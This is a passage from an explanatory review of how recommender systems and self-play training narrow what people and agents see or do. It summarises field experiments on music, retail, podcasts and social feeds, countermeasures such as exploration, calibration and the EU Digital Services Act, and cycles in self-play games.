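Salganik and colleagues attribute the stronger effects in the second version to a stronger social signal. But popular songs also had the best places on the page, so visitors may have picked them regardless of what others had chosen. This alternative explanation matters less for recommenders, which influence people largely through placement, than for a theory of social influence. The participants also differed between the versions, with the share of women rising from 36% to 74%. Comparisons within each version are more reliable because participants were randomly assigned.

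This experiment tests the whole loop, since downloads changed the display and the display changed later downloads. It includes no retraining, because the website only counted downloads. Most people visited only once, and the average visitor listened to fewer than four songs, so the results concern how much the group's choices concentrated on certain songs, not how varied one person's listening is over time.

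*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) also tests rankings that change in response to participants' activity. It combines a mathematical model with simulations and experiments on hundreds of people, and concludes that rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings make extremism and polarisation worse. Polarisation differs from narrowing, because opinions across a population can spread further apart while each person sees a smaller range of them.

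### Shoppers and podcast listeners

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analyse a test on the Canadian website of one of the five largest retailers in North America. For two weeks in August 2013, one group of visitors saw recommendations for products that buyers of the item on the page had also bought. A second group saw products that viewers of the item had also viewed, and a control group saw no recommendations. The test covered 1,138,238 people, with about 12% in the first group and 11% in the second.

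Both panels concentrated purchases on fewer kinds of product, the purchase-based panel more so. The retailer sorts its products into subcategories such as speakers and desktop computers. The best-selling subcategory made up 2.2% of purchases in the control group and 5.6% in the purchase-based group, and the top five together made up 10.0% and 14.5% respectively. Less popular products sold more with the panels than without them, but popular products gained more, so the less popular ones lost market share.

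The effect on individual diversity is less clear. Only 1.5% of visitors bought anything, and those who did bought about 2.5 items on average. Lee and Hosanagar calculated each shopper's Gini coefficient over all 963 of the retailer's subcategories. A shopper who buys from only one subcategory has a coefficient of 0.9990, and one who buys equally from two has 0.9979. The average was about 0.9984 in every group. The groups differed by roughly 0.00005, or one extra subcategory for every twenty shoppers. Lee and Hosanagar wanted a longer test, but the retailer could not run one.

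Lee and Hosanagar also counted how many subcategories had buyers in common. The five best-selling subcategories each shared buyers with an average of 36 others in the control group and 52 in the purchase-based group. They conclude that recommendations helped people explore, but sent similar people to the same products. This would match the diversity paradox that simulations have tried to reproduce, although the evidence for wider individual choice is much weaker than the evidence for concentration.

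The retailer retrained the recommender during the test, but the site-wide loop had little chance to develop. The software started with 60 days of data from the whole site and recalculated the similarities between products every three days, or about four times in two weeks. If sales were steady and the retailer added the new data to the old, purchases by the purchase-based group would have made up only about 2% of the data by day 12. The rest would have come from before the test or from shoppers who saw the other panel or none. The rise in concentration therefore probably reflects one pass through the loop. Shoppers' own clicks also changed their next recommendations, but most people visited only once.

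In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern for podcasts. Their experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 and covered 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Each had a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For just under half of the users, a neural network chose the podcasts, based mainly on the music they had listened to. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country.

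Personalised suggestions on Spotify increased podcast plays by 29%, mostly because more people tried a podcast. Holtz and colleagues then measured the variety of plays across the 13 podcast categories, among people who had played at least one.

| Measure | Effect of personalised suggestions |
|---|---|
| Entropy of each listener's plays | 11.5% lower |
| Differences between listeners | 6.0% higher |
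| Gini coefficient across the top 1,000 podcasts | Fell from 0.69 to 0.64 |

The recommender narrowed the range of podcasts each person heard, but it also made listeners less alike and spread their total plays over more podcasts.

The fall in individual diversity is the least certain of these results. People decided whether to play a podcast after seeing the suggestions, so the listeners in the two groups were no longer comparable. Personalised suggestions may have attracted people who wanted only one kind of show. If people who played nothing are counted as having an entropy of 0, average entropy is 21% higher with personalised suggestions.

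Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever list they saw. They found that personalised suggestions lowered these listeners' entropy by 0.10 bits. They inferred who these people were from their age, gender and length of membership, so the estimate could be wrong if the listeners differed in other relevant ways.

Categories are also a rough measure of variety. Holtz and colleagues divide each play of a podcast equally among its category labels, so one play of a podcast with four labels has an entropy of 2 bits, and one play of a podcast with a single label has 0. If the neural network suggested more podcasts with a single label, entropy would fall even if people listened just as widely. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell how much of the fall in entropy came from this.

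The paper's measure of differences between listeners compares each person's mix of categories with the average mix. It rose from 0.71 to 0.75, but with 13 categories the printed formula can't give a value above about 0.52. The researchers must have calculated something different, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Lee and Hosanagar's because the two studies used different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. The measures cannot be the whole explanation, because plays became less concentrated even when Holtz and colleagues counted individual podcasts instead of categories. The control groups probably matter too. Lee and Hosanagar compare recommendations with no recommendations, whereas Holtz and colleagues compare personalised suggestions with lists of popular podcasts. A list of popular podcasts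 itself concentrates plays, so personalised suggestions can reduce concentration compared with that list and still increase it compared with no list.

The podcast experiment tests only one pass through the loop. Spotify calculated both sets of suggestions beforehand, did not update them during the test, and hid the row once a user had played or followed any podcast. The personalised suggestions did lower the entropy of listening elsewhere in the app by 3.3%, though this may be because people returned to a suggested podcast through their own library. Holtz and colleagues also cite a field experiment in online news by Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019), in which personalisation reduced individual diversity even in parts of the website that were not personalised.

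Most differences between the podcast groups shrank quickly after the test, and some disappeared, so two weeks of personalised suggestions had no lasting effect on what people listened to. But Spotify removed the row soon after the test, and in late May it gave everybody the personalised version. So the follow-up can't show what would have happened if one group had kept personalised suggestions for months while the recommender learned from that group's choices.

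### Feeds and political attitudes

Experiments on social media have mostly tested whether a feed changes people's politics. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). According to a summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

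In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a website that imitated YouTube. They altered the site's recommendations to create what people call filter bubbles and rabbit holes. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. Participants watched videos for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

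The researchers decided how partisan the recommendations would be, so these experiments test one pass through the feedback loop. They do not test whether a recommender that learns from people's clicks would become more partisan over several months, or how that would affect its users.

Small effects would also have been hard to find. In an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) note that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD). One SD is roughly the typical distance between a person's answer and the average. An experiment with two groups of 1,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.125 SD. To have the same chance of detecting 0.02 SD, it would need about 39,000 people in each group. An effect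 of 0.02 SD from one session could still matter if it built up over many sessions, but it might equally fade between them.

Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. X lets users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which reorders posts and adds some from accounts they do not follow. About three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people in the United States completed the study.

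The study was in effect two experiments, since some people switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. Among those who began with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, even though about three times as many people were in that comparison.

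The table separates what people saw, what they did and what they thought.

| Experiment | Exposure | Consumption | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm off | Substantial change in political content | Lower use of the platforms | No detectable effect |
| YouTube-like website | More partisan recommendations, set by the researchers | Average viewing time of 23 minutes | No detectable polarising effect |
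| X, algorithm on | Conservative posts up 0.35 SD, posts by liberal news outlets down 0.43 SD | Engagement up 0.14 SD, more follows of conservative activists | 0.12 SD more conservative on policy and news, no effect on partisanship or polarisation |
| X, algorithm off | Posts by liberal activists down 0.23 SD, posts by liberal and conservative news outlets up 0.50 and 0.28 SD | No significant change in engagement or follows | No significant effect |

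On Facebook and Instagram, what people saw changed substantially while their attitudes did not, so stable attitudes do not show that exposure stayed varied. Attitudes may have held because a few weeks of different posts do not move firm views, or because the changes in content had effects that cancelled out.

Attitudes can also shift without any narrowing of exposure. On X, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds. If the rest were liberal, the entropy of this split rose from 0.30 to 0.45 bits, so the algorithm gave Democrats a slightly more even political mix. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, which hardly changes the entropy. Their attitudes are the ones that appear to have shifted, although the sample was too small for a reliable comparison between parties.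 The algorithm raised the conservative share for both groups, which is a bias but not necessarily a narrowing. A fuller measure of variety would also have to cover topics and sources, and the algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news outlets.

The content of posts can matter in ways that counting conservative and liberal posts does not capture. Gauthier and colleagues describe another independent experiment on X, in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and hostility towards political opponents up or down the feed. This changed affective polarisation, the degree to which people dislike the other party and prefer their own. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautions that the experiment took place in the most heated phase of the 2024 US election and measured only short-term effects. It also tested just one pass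 through the feedback loop, since the researchers set the rule for ordering the posts.

The seven-week experiment comes closer to testing a whole loop, at least for individual users. People who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. To isolate this effect, Gauthier and colleagues compared users' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed, an increase of 60%. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

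The recommendations therefore changed what people followed, which changed what they would see even with the algorithm off. This loop works without retraining because the follow list stores people's earlier reactions. The estimate of its size is uncertain because only 599 participants recorded their feeds at the end, including many who had started on the algorithmic feed. The experiment also provides little evidence about loops that run through X's model, which learns from far more users than the few thousand in the study.

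Gauthier and colleagues suggest that follow lists explain why switching an algorithm off has little effect on attitudes. People who switched it off on X kept following the same accounts, and Facebook and Instagram users may have done the same. However, people who start with the chronological feed have chosen it, so they may also respond differently from other users to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the difference between switching on and switching off, but differences in personality could still explain it.

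## Measures against narrowing in recommender systems

Developers can intervene in the feedback loop when the system collects data, learns from it or chooses what to show. Users and lawmakers can intervene from outside. Earlier sections covered growing item pools, regularisation and penalties on preference shift. Of the technical measures below, exploration has the strongest evidence because Google tested it on live platforms, once with models that trained on separate data for three months. Tests of the other measures use fixed records of past behaviour, so they cannot measure how users react to the new recommendations.

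### Exploring a user's interests

*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of making a Google recommender look for new interests. The recommender is a reinforcement learning agent that summarises a user's history, gives each of 10 million items a probability, and learns to increase the rewards that follow its recommendations.

The first method is an entropy bonus, which adds the entropy of the agent's recommendation probabilities, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the agent's objective during training. This rewards the agent for spreading its recommendations more widely.

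The second method is a surprise bonus. If a user enjoys an item on a topic absent from their past week's history, the method multiplies the agent's reward for that item by a constant, which was 4 in the live test. The agent earns nothing for a surprising item that the user ignores. A third method marks each successful surprise in the user's history, which helps the agent follow up the new interest.

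The table gives results on recorded data. Accuracy measures how well the top 50 items match what the user later consumed. Topic diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that come from different topics. The last column gives the share of recommendations that users enjoyed and came from a topic new to them.

| Training | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Enjoyed surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
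| Ordinary | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| Surprise bonus | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
| Surprise bonus and marker | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

In live tests, the entropy bonus made recommendations more varied but did not significantly increase users' overall enjoyment, and the larger weight slightly reduced it. The surprise bonus increased enjoyment, and the gain grew over the six-week test. Users also came back on more days. Adding the marker improved both results further in a two-week test.

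Chen and colleagues suspect that users care more about surprises they enjoy than about variety itself, since the stronger entropy bonus and the surprise bonus produced almost equally diverse lists. But the entropy version was also much less accurate, which could explain why users liked it less. The surprise bonus beat ordinary training despite being less accurate, so accuracy can't explain that result.

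The surprise bonus acts on individual diversity. It hardly changed how popular the recommended items were, so there is no sign that it reduced collective concentration. The offline tests also limited the agent to the 10 million most popular items of the previous 48 hours, so unnoticed items could not benefit.

### Exploring the catalogue

Exploration can also give unknown items a chance to find an audience, but it can worsen recommendations for the users who see them first. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that exploratory items often do not match a user's interests, so developers regard them as a risk to satisfaction. The benefit comes later and is hard to measure. If 5% of users in an experiment explore the whole catalogue, each new video gets few extra views, and any video that succeeds also becomes available to the control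 group.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this by splitting both users and videos into groups on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. Each group might get, for example, 5% of users and 5% of videos, and users see only their own group's videos. Each video then has about as many potential viewers as it would after a full launch. A creator's videos often all go to the same group, so that the success of one video does not help another video in a different group.

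The control group got the ordinary recommender. In the other group, the recommender reserved some places for videos that were new or had received few positive reactions. After a set number of positive reactions, a video lost its access to the reserved places and had to compete with all the others. Su and colleagues counted only the reactions it received after that point, so views from the reserved places did not inflate the results.

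| Positive reactions | Period | Change in number of videos above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +59% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +54% |

The gap between the groups widened over time because creators in the exploration group made more videos that found an audience. Exploration therefore also changed which videos entered the catalogue, an effect that simulations with a fixed catalogue leave out.

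The number of successful videos can rise without concentration falling. Suppose 1,000 videos in the control group pass 10,000 reactions and ten of these pass 10 million. If both counts are 50% higher in the treatment group, they are 1,500 and 15. The biggest hits are still 1% of successful videos, so success among them is about as uneven as before. A Gini coefficient over the whole catalogue would show whether total viewing became less concentrated.

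Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger catalogue by hiding a random share of the videos from each user for four weeks. They increased the number of candidates so that the ranking system still had as many to choose from. With 20% of videos hidden, for example, the system searched for 125 candidates instead of 100. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew as the test went on. The decline was roughly proportional to the loss of videos that would have found an audience.

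They infer that adding such videos makes users more satisfied, but acknowledge that the benefit may level off. The loss from hiding videos at random need not equal the gain from exploration, because hiding also removes some established favourites, whereas exploration adds videos that users did not know.

Su and colleagues also tested a subtler form of exploration, applying Thompson sampling to the predicted chance that a user will finish a video. The random draws varied more where the model was less certain, mostly for new and less popular videos. In a six-week test, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and individual users reacted positively to videos on 1.25% more topics. In a test that divided videos as well as users between test groups, 5.3% more videos passed 100 positive reactions within a week.

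Su and colleagues also tested how exploration affects later models. They kept one log from users whose recommendations included exploration and another from users whose recommendations did not, because a shared log would hide the effect. They trained a separate model on each log, then used both models in the same recommender, without exploration, so that any difference came from the training data. The model trained on exploration data was less uncertain and satisfied users more, and its advantage grew over three months.

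Of these tests, this one comes closest to testing a countermeasure over repeated retraining, but it measured satisfaction and doesn't show whether the better model recommended a wider range of videos. Measuring satisfaction would also miss the danger in Jiang and co-authors' model, where exploration can find the items that change a user's tastes fastest. Google ran these tests on its own platforms and published mostly relative changes, so outsiders cannot check the underlying counts.

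### Weighting data by the chance of exposure

Inverse-propensity weighting is meant to correct data the system has already collected. The propensity is the probability that a user's reaction to an item enters the data. The method divides each recorded reaction by this probability, so reactions to rarely shown items count for more.

Suppose a system has 1,000 opportunities to show an item and shows it in a random 5% of them. The item gets 5 clicks. If the system counts the times it did not show the item as rejections, it estimates a click rate of 0.5%. Dividing the 5 clicks by 0.05 gives an estimate of 100 clicks per 1,000 opportunities, a rate of 10%.

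Counting clicks per display would also give 10% here, but it overestimates the rate if the system shows the item mainly to people who like it. Suppose half of the 1,000 opportunities involve fans, who click 20% of the time, and half involve other users, who click 4% of the time. The system shows the item to half of the fans and gets 50 clicks from 250 displays. It shows the item to 5% of the others and gets one click from 25 displays. That is 18.5% clicks per display, but the average rate across everyone is 12%. Weighting gives 50/0.5 + 1/0.05 = 120 clicks per 1,000 opportunities, which is the correct 12%.

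The estimate is unstable when the system rarely shows an item. In the first example, each click counts as 20, so one more click would raise the estimate from 10% to 12%. If the true rate is 10%, the estimate is typically off by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points if the system shows the item half of the time. If the system shows the item in 0.1% of opportunities, the item has about a 90% chance of getting no clicks, which makes the estimate 0%, while a single click would make it 100%. If the system never shows the item, the formula would divide zero by zero.

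Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, use the same idea to train and evaluate recommenders. For U users and I items, they estimate the average prediction error as

(1/(U × I)) Σ (error / P),

where P is the propensity and the sum covers only the pairs of user and item in the data. A pair with propensity P appears a fraction P of the time and then counts 1/P times, so on average it counts exactly once. The estimate is therefore correct on average, provided that every propensity is above zero and known.

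They tested this on a table of film ratings whose gaps they had filled with artificial values, so that they knew every rating. They then hid 95% of the ratings, mostly low ones, because people seldom rate films they dislike. One set of predictions gave five stars to some films whose true rating was one. Its average error was 0.102 stars across the full table, but only 0.011 on the visible ratings. Another set gave five stars to films whose true rating was four. Its average error was 0.026 across the full table, but 0.173 on the visible ratings. Anyone comparing the two sets on the visible ratings alone would therefore have chosen the worse one. Weighting the visible ratings gave almost exactly the true error for both sets.

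Weighting also helped with real ratings. Schnabel and colleagues trained a recommender on over 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen themselves, and tested it on randomly chosen songs that users had agreed to rate. Weighting reduced the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test with 290 people rating coats, the error fell from 1.20 to 1.09.

For the songs, the researchers estimated the propensities using 5% of the random ratings. Weighting thus depended on a little random exposure, which exploration provides. Developers know the propensities when they randomise their own lists, but have to estimate them when users choose what to rate. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes checking such estimates for exposure bias as an open problem, and *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) also lists high variance as a weakness.

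Developers can reduce the variance by treating very small propensities as larger than they are, but this brings back some of the bias. In the example with 0.1% exposure, treating the propensity as 1% lowers the estimate from one lucky click to 10%, but it also lowers the average estimate to 1%, a tenth of the true rate.

The bigger problem is that items below a recommender's cut-off may have no chance of being shown (a propensity of zero), so common support in Hardt's sense is lacking. Even accurate estimates don't ensure variety, since the system may still show everyone the same few items. Weighting can reduce collective concentration if the system had underrated rarely shown items. But Schnabel and colleagues measured prediction error and did not test repeated retraining.

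### Separating a recommender's influence from ratings

In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) try to remove the recommender's influence from observed ratings without knowing which items it recommended. They treat these ratings as the sum of users' own preferences and the ratings that recommendations caused.

Their method first breaks the table of ratings into separate patterns, such as a tendency to like both science fiction and horror, and measures the strength of each. It assumes that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user has rated, that users follow suggestions with a fixed probability α, and that the recommender's influence stays limited. If a pattern's true strength is s, repeated recommendations then raise it to

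s / (1 − αs²).

With α = 1, a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.67 and a strength of 0.8 becomes 2.22, so strong patterns grow disproportionately. The method inverts the equation to recover the original strengths, and it classifies ratings that change unusually in the process as influenced by the recommender.

The method flagged 4% to 5% of ratings in two sets of joke ratings collected without a recommender, but 27% of Netflix ratings. On MovieLens, the figure rose from 28% in the smallest dataset to 38% in the largest, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to influence building up over time.

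They also used the two versions of the music experiment by Salganik and co-authors, and flagged 11% of ratings in the first and 15% in the second. They describe the first version as having no download counts, but their figure of 7,149 participants is the total for that version, and most of those people saw the counts. The comparison therefore tests whether the method can tell weaker from stronger influence, and gives little evidence of whether it can detect influence at all.

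The main objection is that shared tastes can look like the effect of a recommender. People who love one horror film often love others without any recommendation. Sinha and colleagues' method flagged 15% to 22% of ratings on two beer sites as influenced by a recommender, compared with 12% for fine foods. They suggest that common features such as alcohol content may explain the higher share. If so, removing the apparent influence would also remove real preferences.

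They leave it to future work to train a recommender on the corrected ratings. The method can therefore be used to look for a loop's influence, but its effects on individual diversity and collective concentration are unknown.

### Re-ranking and calibration

Developers can also leave the model as it is and change the list it produces. Diversity-aware re-ranking typically balances each item's score against its similarity to the items already on the list, so a very similar item needs a higher score to be added.

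In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) proposes a different goal, matching the proportions of a user's past interests. In his example, a user of a Netflix-like service has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A list of ten films chosen only for accuracy can consist entirely of romances. This user is 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film, while in the MovieLens data the top film in a genre is only about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. The user is therefore more likely to play the tenth romance than the top action film.

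Calibration measures the mismatch between the user's history and the list as

C = Σ p log(p/q),

where p is a genre's share of the history and q is its share of the list. To avoid dividing by zero, Steck mixes 1% of p into q. The system then looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × (sum of the films' scores) − λC,

where λ sets the importance of calibration. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the algorithm adds one film at a time.

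Suppose replacing the weakest romance with the best action film reduces the sum of scores by 0.03, and the next two replacements reduce it by 0.07 and 0.11. The table compares the resulting lists, and its last two columns give each list's value without the score that all lists share.

| Romance / action | Score lost | Mismatch C | Value at λ = 0.5 | Value at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0 | 1.13 | −0.57 | −1.02 |
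| 9 / 1 | 0.03 | 0.15 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| 7 / 3 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.02 |

The best list has two action films at λ = 0.5 and three at λ = 0.9. The first action film makes by far the biggest difference, because the measure heavily penalises losing an interest completely.

Short lists limit what calibration can do. *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations* (Kaya and Bridge, 2019) gives the example of a user whose interests divide 60%, 30% and 10%, and a list of five items. The smallest interest's share is half an item, so it gets either none or one, which is twice its share.

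Calibration costs some accuracy, for the same reason that preserving the proportions did in Taori and Hashimoto's photo-tagging example.

If a user plays everything recommended, ten lists of ten romances raise the share of romance in the user's history from 70% to 85%, while calibrated lists keep it at 70%. Calibration slows further narrowing of individual diversity but does not reverse past narrowing. If earlier recommendations had already pushed the share to 85%, calibrated lists would keep it there.

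Steck acknowledges that calibration cannot help a user escape a filter bubble, and proposes mixing other genres into the target. With five genres and a 20% weight on an even spread, the target for this user becomes 60% romance, 28% action and 4% for each of the other three. In his tests on historical data, re-ranking changes the lists, but such tests cannot measure how users' histories would develop over repeated retraining. Calibration also may not reduce collective concentration, because every action fan could get the same three action films.

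### A loop that corrects itself

Some recommenders are language models that write the title of the item to recommend. Developers often train them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The chosen answer is an item the user consumed, and the rejected answer is usually drawn at random from the other items.

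Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, show that this exaggerates popularity. For a given user, let p be an item's probability of being the chosen item and q its probability of being the rejected one. DPO's ideal result multiplies the item's original probability by

(p/q)^(1/b),

and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The setting b, which the paper calls β, controls how far the model may move from where it started. Suppose A accounts for 60% of the chosen items and B for 40%, and that the original model and the random rejections treat them equally. At b = 0.5, the trained model recommends A 69% of the time. At b = 0.1, it recommends A 98% of the time. No feedback from users is needed for this concentration.

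SPRec is a form of self-play because the model learns from its own earlier outputs. In each round, SPRec collects recommendations from the current model and trains the model on real user choices. It then runs DPO with those choices as the preferred answers and the collected recommendations as the rejected ones.

Suppose users choose item A 60% of the time and item B 40%, but the model recommends A 90% of the time and B 10%. Each training pair contains a real choice as the example to follow and a model output as the example to avoid. In 100 pairs, A is therefore the chosen item 60 times and the rejected item 90 times, while B is chosen 40 times and rejected 10 times. Training on these pairs makes A less likely and B more likely, so the loop can correct the model's bias towards A. Loops that narrow behaviour instead train the model to imitate its own outputs.

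The correction can still be too strong. According to the same formula, if each round of training reached its ideal result, the error (measured on a logarithmic scale) would be multiplied by 1 − 1/b. The error would shrink if b were above 0.5, but if b were lower, it would grow and change sign each round. Real training stops short of the ideal, and SPRec also trains directly on real choices, so this calculation does not predict SPRec's behaviour. It does suggest that developers should check how the model changes from round to round.

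The table compares SPRec with BIGRec, the language-model recommender it builds on. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Distinct titles among recommendations | Recommendations going to the three most recommended titles | Correct item in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 19.4 → 28.1 | 25.6 → 15.1 | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Goodreads | 14.2 → 20.9 | 31.7 → 21.7 | 3.1 → 3.3 |
| CDs and vinyl | 32.0 → 38.6 | 26.0 → 16.7 | 1.3 → 1.4 |
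| Steam games | 19.4 → 29.3 | 39.1 → 25.6 | 7.8 → 9.1 |

SPRec reduced the concentration of recommendations in every case, and accuracy rose slightly. On Goodreads, however, it was less accurate than a method that used DPO with random rejections, which found the correct book 4.2% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also ran SPRec with random rejected items to test whether self-play itself was responsible for the improvement. On MovieLens, the top three titles received 22.2% of recommendations with random items and 15.1% with self-play, so self-play accounted for much of the improvement. On Steam, the shares were 25.3% and 25.6% respectively, so self-play did not reduce the share further.

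These figures describe recommendations that no users reacted to. SPRec went through repeated rounds of training, but the record of real choices stayed the same. On a platform, earlier recommendations would already have shaped those choices. SPRec pulls the model back towards the popularity of items in its data, so it would reproduce any concentration that a feedback loop had caused in that data.

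### User settings and European law

Users can sometimes change or switch off a recommender. The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires some of these choices by law. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language and to describe any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them easily where the recommendations appear.

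Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess serious risks, including those from their recommenders, at least once a year and to reduce the risks they find. The listed risks include harm to media pluralism and public debate, but a narrow taste in music or films would not obviously count.

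In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make it easier for Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to choose a feed not based on profiling, and to stop the apps from undoing that choice. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including its personalised recommender, breached the Digital Services Act by encouraging compulsive use. These cases concerned control over the feed and time spent, so neither tested whether the law makes consumption more varied.

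A setting has little effect on the whole platform if few people use it. In the study of X by Gauthier and co-authors, only about a quarter of participants were using the chronological feed when the study began. These participants were volunteers outside the EU, so the figure is a poor guide to how many Europeans use the options the Act requires.

The same study also found that users who switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, so a user who wants to undo its influence may have to unfollow those accounts too.

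The Act does not specify what the option without profiling must show. A platform could list the newest items, the most popular ones or a random selection, and the effects would differ. A single list of the most popular items would show everyone the same things and could increase homogenisation and collective concentration. In the Spotify podcast test, popular lists concentrated overall listening more than personalised suggestions did, but probably made individual listening more varied. An option without profiling could likewise concentrate overall consumption while making each person's consumption more varied.

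## Why training against copies of itself can narrow an agent

Self-play can narrow an agent in three ways. In some games, learning to beat the latest copy brings back weaknesses that earlier copies had overcome. In most large games, the agent gets little practice in positions that its copies rarely reach. In cooperative games, it can settle on an arbitrary convention that only its copies share. Several algorithms address these problems, but most of their guarantees hold only for two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

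### Cycles

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The table gives the score of the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock trains against its latest copy until it finds the best response, which is the policy that scores highest against that copy. It switches to paper. The best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Each new copy beats the one before by the largest possible score, but after three rounds the agent is back where it started.

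The agent's exploitability, the most an opponent can gain against it on average, never falls. It is 1 for an agent that always plays the same move and 0 for an agent that plays each move a third of the time, because every reply to the second agent averages a score of 0. Developers who tracked only the agent's score against its previous copy would see a win every time and might mistake it for progress.

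An agent that starts with a varied policy can still narrow. If the first copy plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, the best response is to play paper every time, which wins 40% of games and loses 30%. Training the agent until it plays this best response lowers its entropy from 1.57 bits to 0 and raises its exploitability from 0.1 to 1. Each later copy also plays only one move, although all three moves appear over the course of training.

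### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate the part of a game in which self-play makes progress from the part in which it goes round in circles. They write φ(v, w) for agent v's score against agent w. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f and

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. An agent's rating is its average score against all agents. The transitive part is the difference between two agents' ratings, and the cyclic part is the rest of the score. In the cyclic part, each agent's scores average to zero over all opponents, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

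The table shows goal differences between three successive versions of a football-playing agent, with ratings of −1, 0 and 1. It covers two invented cases, one with a small cyclic part and one with a large one.

| Match | Difference in ratings | Small cyclic part | Result | Large cyclic part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 against version 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Version 3 against version 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
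| Version 3 against version 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Version 3 has the best average in both cases. It beats both earlier versions when the cyclic part is small. When the cyclic part is large, it beats version 2 by more goals but loses to version 1, so a big win over the latest copy is not evidence of all-round improvement.

The split depends on which agents researchers include, because the ratings are averages over them. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply stronger. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems outclassed could always be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed yet.

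### Why self-play works in chess and Go

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, but in chess and Go strength is mostly transitive. A player who beats a strong opponent will usually beat weaker ones too. The Elo rating system, which both games use, relies on this. It puts the probability that v beats w at

1/(1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))),

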